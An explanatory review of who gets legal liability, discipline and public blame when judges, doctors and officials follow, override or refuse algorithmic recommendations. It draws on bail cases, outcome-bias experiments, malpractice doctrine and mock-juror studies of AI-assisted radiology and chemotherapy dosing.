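# Credit and blame for people who override algorithms or take humans out of automated decisions

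## Overriding, refusing and automating: who is judged, and for what

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use algorithms to estimate how likely something is, and often to advise what to do about it. Usually a person still makes the decision. That person can follow the advice, go against it or never look at it, and someone more senior decides whether a person has to take part at all. When such a decision goes wrong, who is held responsible can depend on who chose what. Bail is a clear example because the choice is simply whether to release a defendant before trial. American courts have used formulas to score defendants since at least the 1970s.

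### One bail case, four ways of deciding it

In April 2017 New Jersey State Police arrested a man on a charge of possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. A state court released him the next day without money bail. Three days later, according to a lawsuit by the victim's mother, he murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. The complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), said the man went free because he had a low score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a nine-factor formula that estimates from court records whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. New Jersey judges must consider the score and the release conditions that come with it but may reject both, so on the mother's account the judge followed the tool without being required to.

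The mother argued that the PSA was defective because it left out firearm possession as a sign of risk. A judge who gave the firearm charge more weight might have overridden the PSA and ordered detention. If the allegations are right, Christian Rodgers would then have lived, but nobody would have known that the override saved him, because the file would have shown a low-risk defendant in jail.

If the court had had no tool, the judge would have decided within minutes from the charge, the record and the lawyers' arguments, and after the killing there would have been no score to cite for or against the judge. Many courts have no such tool. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a 2022 count of eleven states that use one everywhere and 228 counties in other states.

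In the fourth version, the state takes the judge out of routine cases. A rule releases every defendant below a set score, including the man, without anyone considering him individually. A complaint about his release can therefore only be about the rule.

The judge is an *operator*, a person who handles individual cases with an algorithm's help, as are doctors, drivers of partly automated cars and insurance claims reviewers. The legislature or court administration that adopts the tool, declines it or writes the automatic rule is a *system owner*, which decides whether an algorithm is used and whether a human takes part. Discussions tend to conflate the two because both can "reject the algorithm", but they reject different things. An operator *overrides* an algorithm by deciding one case against its recommendation or by taking over from a machine that is already acting. *Refusal* means not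 consulting, or not adopting, an available algorithm, and both operators and system owners can refuse. Esthappan describes earlier fieldwork in one southern courtroom where the judges regarded risk scores as a way of supervising and deskilling them, and in effect ignored the scores.

If an algorithm gives only a prediction, a person may have nothing to override. A prediction states how likely something is, such as a 35 per cent chance of rearrest, while a recommendation is an action. Somebody has to pick a threshold to turn a prediction into a recommendation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, treat that choice as a normative one that no data can settle. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also distinguishes predictions from recommendations and shows that the difference matters in practice.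 Kentucky judges set money bail less often once the state attached release advice to risk levels they could already see.

Albright places decision systems on a range with four settings: humans get no algorithmic information, they get predictions, they get predictions with recommendations, or a rule dictates the outcome. In all but the last, there is, at least on paper, a *human in the loop*, someone who must approve an automated decision or can change it before it takes effect. The term covers people with very different amounts of control. A Kentucky judge could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer over the phone. A *nominal reviewer* formally signs off but lacks the time, information or authority to change anything, and may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system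 they barely controlled. In data protection law, a decision without meaningful human involvement is a *solely automated decision*.

### What anyone can see afterwards

A court file can show whether the judge followed the tool, but for half of the possible outcomes, no record shows whether the judge was right.

| What the judge did | It turned out well | It turned out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to release | The defendant returns to court and commits no crime. Visible in the records, though nobody has a reason to look. | The defendant offends or disappears. Visible, and the judge can point to the recommendation. |
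| Overrode advice to detain, and released | The defendant returns. Visible, but one good result does not refute a high score. | The defendant offends or disappears. Visible, with the tool's warning on file. |
| Followed advice to detain | Jail prevented a crime. Not visible. | Jail held someone who would have done no harm. Not visible. |
| Overrode advice to release, and detained | Jail prevented a crime that the tool had rated unlikely. Not visible. | Jail held someone harmless, as the tool had suggested. Not visible. |

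Visibility depends on whether the defendant is released, not on whether the judge agreed with the algorithm. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives a case from the lower half of the table. A Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who was arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. No record can show whether he would have come to court if the judge had let him go home. Money bail tilts the evidence a little further because, as Albright points out, a defendant who pays it and then offends makes the harsh choice look correct.

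In the first half of 2017, New Jersey courts released about 18,000 people on non-monetary conditions and granted 3,307 motions for detention, according to the complaint. One of those releases led to a federal lawsuit, but none of the people detained could prove that they would have stayed out of trouble if released.

Statisticians call this the selective label problem, where the outcome exists only for the people the judge released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against filling the gap with the record of released defendants who look similar on paper, because the judge may have jailed the others for reasons that the data do not contain. Where courts assign cases at random and some judges are more lenient than others, researchers can use the lenient judges' releases to estimate what the stricter judges' detainees would have done. Using methods of this general kind, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang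 (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a later version of the work suggests the minority who beat the algorithm are better at picking relevant signals out of the case file. With enough cases, these methods can show whether a court system's judges override well on the whole, but not whether a particular detention was a mistake.

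### Judging the decision by its result

Visible outcomes do more damage because people give them too much weight. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time, even though outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was sound. The standard demonstration is a series of experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988).

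An outcome can be good evidence about a decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes, for example, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. So they told their subjects everything relevant, including the odds, so that any remaining effect of the outcome would count as a bias. In the first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the man recovered in one version and died in another. Every student rated the decision in both versions, which were placed well apart in a list of 15 cases. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged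 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 of a point.

That is a modest gap on a six-point range, and students gave both versions the same mark in nearly half the pairs. But the design reduced the effect, because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, though all four had rated the successes higher.

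The first experiment had only 20 students, so it was weak evidence for a general claim. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version instead of both. It found that outcomes affected how people rated the quality of a decision.

The third experiment bears most closely on bail. Forty subjects judged choices between simple gambles. A fair roulette wheel decided the results, so subjects could not suspect the chooser of having extra information. On a scale from −30 to 30, passing up a sure $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300 scored 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. Baron and Hershey also told subjects what would have happened under the other choice, which affected the ratings too. Taking the sure $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have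 won. People do judge a decision-maker partly by the result of the option not chosen, if they learn what it would have been. After a detention, they never learn what would have happened on release, so even this rough correction is missing and the bias affects only judgments of releases.

None of these experiments involved an algorithm, and the subjects rated quality of thinking, not blame. Baron and Hershey accept that punishing people more for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew. A recorded risk score weakens that reason somewhat, because it preserves part of the information the judge had, which an evaluator can use to assess the decision rather than the result.

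### Four things that can happen to the person who decided

"Being held responsible" covers at least four consequences, and they can come apart completely in a single case.

*Legal liability* means having to answer in court, typically by paying money. In negligence law it depends on the *standard of care*, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the circumstances. Christian Rodgers's mother instead brought product liability claims against the foundation that had developed the PSA. The district court dismissed them because it held that the PSA was information and guidance, not a product. It added that a judge's complete discretion to reject the recommendation was an obstacle to showing that the tool had caused the death. On that reasoning, a human in the loop protects the maker of the algorithm. The reasoning is little tested, because on appeal Krause (2020),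 in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, writing for a three-judge panel in a non-precedential opinion, affirmed only on the ground that the PSA was not a product and did not reach the question of causation. The mother had also sued two New Jersey officials, the closest the case had to system owners, but the claims against them were dismissed at an earlier stage, without prejudice.

*Professional discipline* comes from whoever can suspend, remove or strike off. North Carolina tightened it for magistrates, who often make the first bail decision, after a man whom a magistrate had released was charged with killing Iryna Zarutska on a Charlotte train in August 2025. *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2025) explains that an order releasing a defendant who faces a violent charge or has three or more recent convictions must now contain written findings that explain the conditions of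 release. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 7A-173. Suspension; removal; reinstatement*, a magistrate who fails to make required findings risks suspension or removal. The new duties do not apply to a magistrate who keeps the same defendant in jail.

*Public blame or credit* requires no rule. The Washington Times reported that after the Charlotte killing, House Republicans sought the magistrate's removal in a letter that accused her of "a willful failure to perform the duties of her office". The Wisconsin case of November 2021 is closer to an override. Milwaukee prosecutors recommended bail of $1,000 for a man whom the risk assessment rated very likely to commit a new crime, and a court commissioner agreed. Days after his release he drove through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, killing six people and injuring more than 60. Commentators called on the district attorney, John Chisholm,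 to resign, and residents asked the governor to remove him. But nobody had decided to defy the tool. According to WPR's *'There are no excuses'*, Chisholm told county supervisors that an overworked junior prosecutor could not see the assessment because it was not in the computer. According to FOX6 News's *Darrell Brooks trial*, she had failed to look at it. The public treated an accident of workload much as it might have treated a deliberate override, and blamed the elected head of the office. A lawyer for the governor's administration then found the removal complaint invalid, partly because it alleged no facts showing neglect of duty, and Chisholm received no formal penalty.

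Judges know that they risk more blame for being lenient than for being harsh. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, and many feared releasing someone who went on to do harm; one called it "your worst nightmare". Esthappan found no comparable public accountability for needless detention, and no political consequences for being harsher than the score. Some judges cited the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. They were using it as *reputational cover*, the protection a person expects from being able to say that they followed a recommendation.

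*Standing with colleagues* is the hardest of the four to document, and probably the one operators feel most often. Baron and Hershey mention a 1984 study in which managers counted good outcomes among their criteria for rating other managers' decisions. Professional culture can also discourage people from using the tool. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute stresses organisational influences on professionals' resistance to algorithms. In a courthouse where the other judges ignore the score, a judge may have to explain following it more than overriding it.

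System owners face the same four consequences, but in a different way, because nobody sees their decisions one defendant at a time. In 2025, besides disciplining magistrates, North Carolina's legislature abolished release on a written promise to appear and created a presumption against release on violent charges. No algorithm was involved, but the change, like an automatic rule, leaves less to the operator's judgment and more to a written text. WFAE (2025), Charlotte's public radio station, reported that local leaders expected a larger jail population as a result. Some of the extra detainees would have returned to court without incident. They belong in the lower half of the table, and because no one can identify them, the legislators are unlikely to hear about any of them by name.

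An operator's worst release can be traced to a date, a victim and a signature, whereas a system owner's mistake may show up only as a change in a rate, if anyone measures it. People who keep humans in decisions and people who remove them are therefore probably treated differently, but it isn't obvious which group is treated more harshly. A system owner who removes the human loses someone who might have caught an error, but also someone who might have taken the blame for it. Evidence from particular professions is needed to establish whether the two groups are treated differently, and whether that affects what organisations choose to automate.

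## Doctors who disagree with, follow or refuse an algorithm

Patients harmed by a doctor can sue for damages, but American judges are immune from such suits over their rulings. Courts hearing malpractice cases therefore have to decide whether the doctor's decision was reasonable at the time, a question that people angry about a judge's bad release decision can ignore. Few cases about medical algorithms have reached court, so most of the evidence comes from legal doctrine and from experiments in which ordinary people act as jurors.

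### What a patient has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues a doctor for it has to prove that the doctor owed them a *duty* of care, *breached* that duty by falling below the standard of care, and thereby *caused* them a real *injury*. A treating doctor nearly always owes this duty. To prove causation, the patient has to show that they would more likely than not have avoided the injury if the doctor had met the standard.

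An algorithm matters mainly to whether a doctor breached the duty of care. The older American rule protected doctors who followed the customary practice of their profession. By 2009, almost half of the states had instead adopted a test of what a reasonable physician would do, according to *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019). Under that test, a court can find a practice negligent even if the whole profession follows it. English courts still defer to the profession, within limits. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and under *Bolitho* (1997) that opinion must also have a logical basis. English law imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making a wrong choice as such, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026).

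In theory, that principle prevents the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured. But nobody can sue without an injury, so every juror knows from the start that the decision turned out badly.

### Eight combinations of advice and decision

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out who would be liable under existing American law. Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend a dose of a chemotherapy drug. They vary whether the system recommends the standard dose or an unusual one, whether the recommendation is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

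| The AI recommends | Is it right? | The doctor | The patient | Is the doctor exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | follows | does well | No, there is no injury |
| Standard dose | Yes | rejects, gives unusual dose | suffers harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | follows | suffers harm | Probably not, the care was standard |
| Standard dose | No | rejects, gives unusual dose | does well | No, there is no injury |
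| Unusual dose | Yes | follows | does well | No, there is no injury |
| Unusual dose | Yes | rejects, gives standard dose | suffers harm | Probably not, the care was standard |
| Unusual dose | No | follows | suffers harm | Yes |
| Unusual dose | No | rejects, gives standard dose | does well | No, there is no injury |

The scheme is deliberately crude, since in practice a patient can do badly on the right dose and well on the wrong one. Still, it shows that the AI's advice does not affect the legal result. The doctor risks liability in two rows, once for overriding the advice and once for following it, and in both an unusual dose did harm. An override is legally risky only when the doctor departs from standard care by making it.

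A doctor who thinks mainly about lawsuits should therefore let the AI confirm the usual treatment but never change it. Patients would then lose whatever the AI adds beyond the usual treatment. In the sixth row, the doctor who rejected the dose that would have helped is probably safe from liability, even though the AI's recommendation of it is in the patient's file. A doctor who was right to override the AI also gains nothing legally, because the fourth and eighth rows end as the first does, with no injury and no case.

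Price and colleagues expected two of these results to change as AI became more accepted. A doctor who followed bad advice to give an unusual dose might be able to cite the AI in defence, and a doctor who rejected good advice might become liable for ignoring it. They expected the defence to arrive "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations", as quoted in HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization*.

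### When refusing the tool could itself be negligent

All eight rows assume that the doctor consulted the AI. The law on people who never look at an available tool goes back to a shipping case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing two coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York when both barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no radio receivers, which would have brought a storm warning in time. Some tug owners had fitted radios and others had not, so carrying one was not an established custom. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, ruled for a federal appeals court that the tugs were at fault anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices and courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

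Judge Hand later turned the idea into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that running an AI check on a brain scan costs $20 and prevents a missed bleed in one scan out of 10,000, and that a missed bleed does $1 million of damage. Then P × L is $100, and a hospital that saves the $20 is negligent. (The figures are invented.)

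Courts were slower to second-guess doctors than tug owners, but they eventually did. Froomkin and colleagues use X-rays as an example. In 1910 a Washington State court would not treat failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, because witnesses said that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a claim. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court went further and found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although their profession did not require it at that age. Other courts did not follow *Helling* directly. Courts can also accept a technology too readily. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring could halve deaths during labour. Later studies undermined this, but juries kept finding against doctors who had not used the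 monitors properly or at all.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that diagnostic AI will become part of the standard of care, as the X-ray did, but faster. Most new medical technology requires expensive equipment and training and brings its own risks, but diagnostic software can run anywhere on data the hospital already collects, so the burden of adopting it is small. Once studies show that the software diagnoses better than doctors do, refusing to use it becomes unreasonable in states that judge doctors by what a reasonable physician would do. In states that still defer to custom, doctors come under pressure to use it later, when most specialists do. American doctors can often defend a minority practice by showing that a respectable school of thought supports it, but that defence would not cover a minority that simply declines to modernise. A hospital that kept relying on human diagnosis would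 face claims alongside its doctors. A doctor who overrides a machine with a clearly better record would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", in their words. They regard this as a reason to change the law, since doctors who never dare to disagree would stop supplying the independent diagnoses needed to check and retrain the machine.

Their argument assumes a machine that is demonstrably better, which was mostly a forecast in 2019 but is less so now. Berz cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of published case studies, while experienced physicians had less than a quarter of that success rate. She nevertheless rejects their conclusion. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor in court, and it may do badly on patients like the claimant even if its average is good. In stress tests, machine-learning models with good overall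 statistics have failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. If nobody can estimate P for the patient in question, Hand's formula gives no answer (and it is not part of English law). Berz argues that a duty to use AI needs regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, and enough published information for doctors to judge where the tool works. If those conditions were met, she would expect a doctor to use the tool or to give a better reason than unease for not using it.

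Both sides expect refusal to become risky at some point. Froomkin and colleagues would let good performance data trigger the duty to use the tool, while Berz would wait for an institution to vouch for it, so the decision would rest with something like a system owner instead of the individual doctor. Her version is easier on operators, who could hardly be expected to audit software while seeing patients.

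Refusing to use the AI also gives the doctor a practical advantage that neither rule removes. When a doctor overrides the AI, its answer stays on file and the patient's lawyer can quote it. If the doctor never used the tool, the patient has to prove that it would have found the problem. That may require running the software version in use at the time on the data from that time, which Froomkin and colleagues expect to be difficult for systems that keep changing. Berz argues that courts may hold missing records against whoever controlled them, but that helps the patient only if someone had a record to keep.

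By late 2026 no court seems to have held a doctor negligent for refusing or overriding an AI tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published that October, failing to use AI is not yet negligent because its use is not yet customary. The review cites a September article by the ethicist Sokol, who reported that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims with AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI. The visible complaints in Britain so far seem to be more about using AI badly than about declining to use it.

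*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts think the doctor remains responsible for the final decision. The English claims body, NHS Resolution, tells clinicians to treat AI as support for their judgement unless the AI is explicitly authorised to do more. Its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, so an NHS doctor probably has more to fear from the regulator than from damages. American doctors have less protection, and in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Docs' AI angst*. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for errors by products they require doctors to use.

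### How mock jurors judge an override

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) was the first experiment on these questions, and it tested the four rows of the table in which the patient is harmed. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer case, in which the standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one was 4,500 mg. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores implying less liability. The researchers dropped about a third of the participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with everyone included.

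In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans in 2023. They also surveyed 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. The average ratings can be compared with what the doctrine predicts.

| The doctor | Doctrine | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
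|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | Protected | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | Exposed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | Protected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Exposed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The Americans surveyed in 2020 ranked the middle two rows in the opposite order from the doctrine. They judged a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice more favourably than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Following the AI therefore already gave doctors some of the protection that Price and colleagues expected courts to recognise later. Participants also gave weight to standard care, so they ranked the doctor who overrode standard advice last. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice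 law may encourage doctors to accept AI advice, whereas legal scholars had feared it would discourage them.

The repeat study found the same general pattern among Americans, but it was much weaker. The penalty for rejecting standard advice rather than following it fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. For unusual advice, it fell from 0.54 to 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The questionnaires differed, so the drop may not mean that the public has become more tolerant of doctors who override AI. The 2023 questionnaire told people to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit in which nobody disputed that the treatment had caused the harm, and its question mentioned whether the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The safer reading is that the penalty for overriding standard advice is real and that its size depends on how people are asked.

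### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict rather than a rating of reasonableness, and it included a comparison without AI, which neither chemotherapy study had. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed cancer. Bernstein calls the participants "everyday people" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

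The software in these cases flags a scan as abnormal or passes it as normal. This is closer to a prediction than a recommendation, but a radiologist who reports a flagged scan as clear has visibly disagreed with the software. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
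|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had caught it, the share siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had made the same mistake, the radiologist gained little or nothing, and the 6.3-point difference for the bleed could easily be chance. An AI's agreement is therefore a weak defence for a radiologist, at least when jurors know nothing about its accuracy, but its disagreement strongly supports the patient's case. *Doctors who disagree with AI could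 face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research in November 2026 that points in the same direction.

Telling participants how often the AI errs changed their answers a lot for the bleed and less for the cancer. The 1 per cent figure is a false omission rate, the share of scans the AI passed as normal that contain an abnormality. It helps the defence because if software that almost never misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see.

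The effect of the 50 per cent figure is harder to justify. This false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans that turn out to be normal, cut the proportion of jurors siding with the patient from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent in the bleed case. But at that rate a flagged scan still has an even chance of containing a bleed, which is a very good reason to look again before anyone gives the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse. Jurors may not have been reasoning from the number at all. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. If so, almost any error rate might help a defendant, whether or not it is relevant to the case.

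A radiologist who wants to use this defence needs figures that the manufacturer or hospital is more likely to have. Bettelheim and Owens note that the American Medical Association's November proposals would also require AI companies to disclose performance data.

### Reading the scan before seeing the answer

In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group varied how the radiologist used the AI. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but worsens bleeding, so they order a brain scan first. The AI flags the scan, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the patient gets the drug and suffers permanent brain damage. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, half of the 282 participants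 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's answer already available. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it.

After a single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after a double read. If the two workflows made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 trials. In the earlier study, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI. The double-read figure is close to this, so reading the scan independently first appears to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing. This comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two studies used separate groups of participants.

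Nobody knows why reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer works. A radiologist who does this puts in more effort and also forms an opinion before the AI can influence it. The study changed both things at once, and the preprint's conclusion allows either explanation. A study in which radiologists read twice after seeing the AI's answer would separate the two explanations. If the order is what matters, a hospital could have radiologists record a quick first impression and save most of the time that a full second reading takes. Having one radiologist read a scan twice also differs from the double reading that several countries use in cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan.

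In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice of workflow as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to make for itself. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, where he says the people who need the results include hospitals deciding which workflow to impose. The system owner and the operator have different interests here, because the hospital chooses the workflow and saves the time, while the jury judges the radiologist's conduct. A hospital that employs its radiologists will normally share the cost of a lost case, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital is less likely to share the cost of their cases.

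### How other doctors judge

Doctors' judgments of other doctors matter because patients' lawyers need doctors to testify against doctors, and because peers decide much of a doctor's professional standing. Tacconelli and colleagues asked the 248 German physicians in their study to imagine themselves as independent medical experts appointed by a court. In Germany, such an expert's opinion often decides the case.

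The physicians rated the doctor more favourably than the public did, by about two-thirds of a point compared with the Americans. They were also more favourable to following the AI. A doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice scored 6.07, almost the same as one who followed advice to give the standard dose, whereas both groups of laypeople preferred the standard dose. The lowest score, 5.31, again went to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. The physicians rated every decision as fairly reasonable, but they showed no sign of preferring the colleague who used independent judgement.

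The sample came from four university hospitals, was smaller than planned, and probably included few people with experience as court experts. The physicians judged only whether a single decision was defensible, but a doctor might consider a colleague's reliance on AI entirely reasonable and still think less of the colleague's skill or decline to refer a patient to them. The ratings do suggest that an expert witness would not automatically side with a doctor who had overridden the AI.

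### From questionnaires to verdicts

All of these participants read a short case and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and then deliberate. Deliberation could enlarge the AI's effect. If 73 per cent of jurors lean towards the patient before discussion instead of 56 per cent, the minority will find it harder to hold out, so a moderate difference between individuals might become a larger difference between verdicts. But the difference might also disappear if a juror points out that software makes mistakes.

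Expert witnesses probably matter more. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the radiology participants were told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used by others in the circumstances. Nobody told them what an ordinary radiologist would have seen on that scan, so they may have treated the AI as the expert. In a trial, each side would bring a radiologist to say whether the bleed was visible, and the defence would attack the software's record. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how competing experts would affect their result. The judge would also have to let the jury hear the error rates.

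Most claims settle before they reach a jury, usually without publicity. This makes it hard to check the experiments against real cases, and is one reason the radiology group used invented ones. The findings are still relevant because lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate a settlement. An AI flag in the file could therefore raise the amount even if no juror ever sees it. No published figures show whether this is happening.

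The most important limit of these experiments is that the AI was correct in every version in which a doctor disagreed with it. This is realistic for lawsuits over missed diagnoses, since when a radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm there is no injured patient to sue. But the experiments therefore measure the penalty for a mistaken override, not how people judge doctors who override often and are usually right. Participants also never judged a radiologist who believed a false alarm and so withheld a treatment the patient needed, or a doctor who had the tool and refused to open it. The no-AI version comes closest to a refusal, but participants had no reason to think that the radiologist had turned anything down.

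Disagreeing with an AI may still be the legally safer course for a doctor who has good grounds. All the experiments begin after the harm has happened, whereas a doctor's overall risk is

P(harm) × P(losing the case, given harm).

The brain-bleed results can illustrate the trade-off if each juror's answer is treated as a verdict. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9 per cent of the time when disagreeing with the AI led to harm, and 50 per cent of the time when agreeing did. A doctor who disagrees therefore runs less legal risk than one who agrees if disagreeing leads to harm less than about 69 per cent as often as agreeing does (50 divided by 72.9). Few doctors could tell whether they meet that condition without the AI's error rate and a record of their own past disagreements.

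## Officials and employees who follow or reject an algorithm

Mock jurors blame a doctor more when a correct AI disagreed. Legal scholars had predicted similar blame for public officials, and they also expected that following an algorithm would protect the official. Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can cite a precise-looking number that the judge chose to ignore. A judge who adopts the recommendation "can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification". Judges therefore have a reason not to override the score even when they doubt it. Surden objects that this shifts accountability from the judge to the system, and from the public sector to the company that built it.

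Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, also doubts that officials would resist algorithms, but for a different reason. Most citizens and courts would need experts to explain a complex algorithm, and would probably lack the confidence to challenge what the experts told them. On this account, officials would defer even if nobody ever blamed them, so evidence about blame can test only Surden's explanation.

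### A judge, a drunk driver and a dead pedestrian

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran that test in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Their scenario is very close to Surden's, which they had not seen when they designed theirs. A judge must decide whether a repeat drunk driver goes to prison or gets probation. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the driver later crashes while drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone in one version and has advice in the other six, from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either for probation, which the judge follows, or for prison, which the judge rejects.

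Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers pooled two American samples, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks in June 2021 and one of 1,842 people from a University of Chicago survey panel. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, including that following the algorithm would reduce blame and disregarding it would increase blame.

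The judge who followed the algorithm and the judge who rejected it both drew slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, by about 9 and 6 per cent of the scale respectively. The difference between following and rejecting the algorithm was not statistically significant. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Advice from the probation officer had about the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

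These effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 of a standard deviation across all the versions, and they made no difference to whether participants would vote for the judge. In March 2022 Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 people and only three versions: no advice, algorithm followed and algorithm rejected. Both increases were smaller this time and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the small rise in blame may not be real. The more important result for Surden's prediction is that following the algorithm did not protect the judge in any of the three samples. Judges may still expect it to protect their reputations, as the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges suggests.

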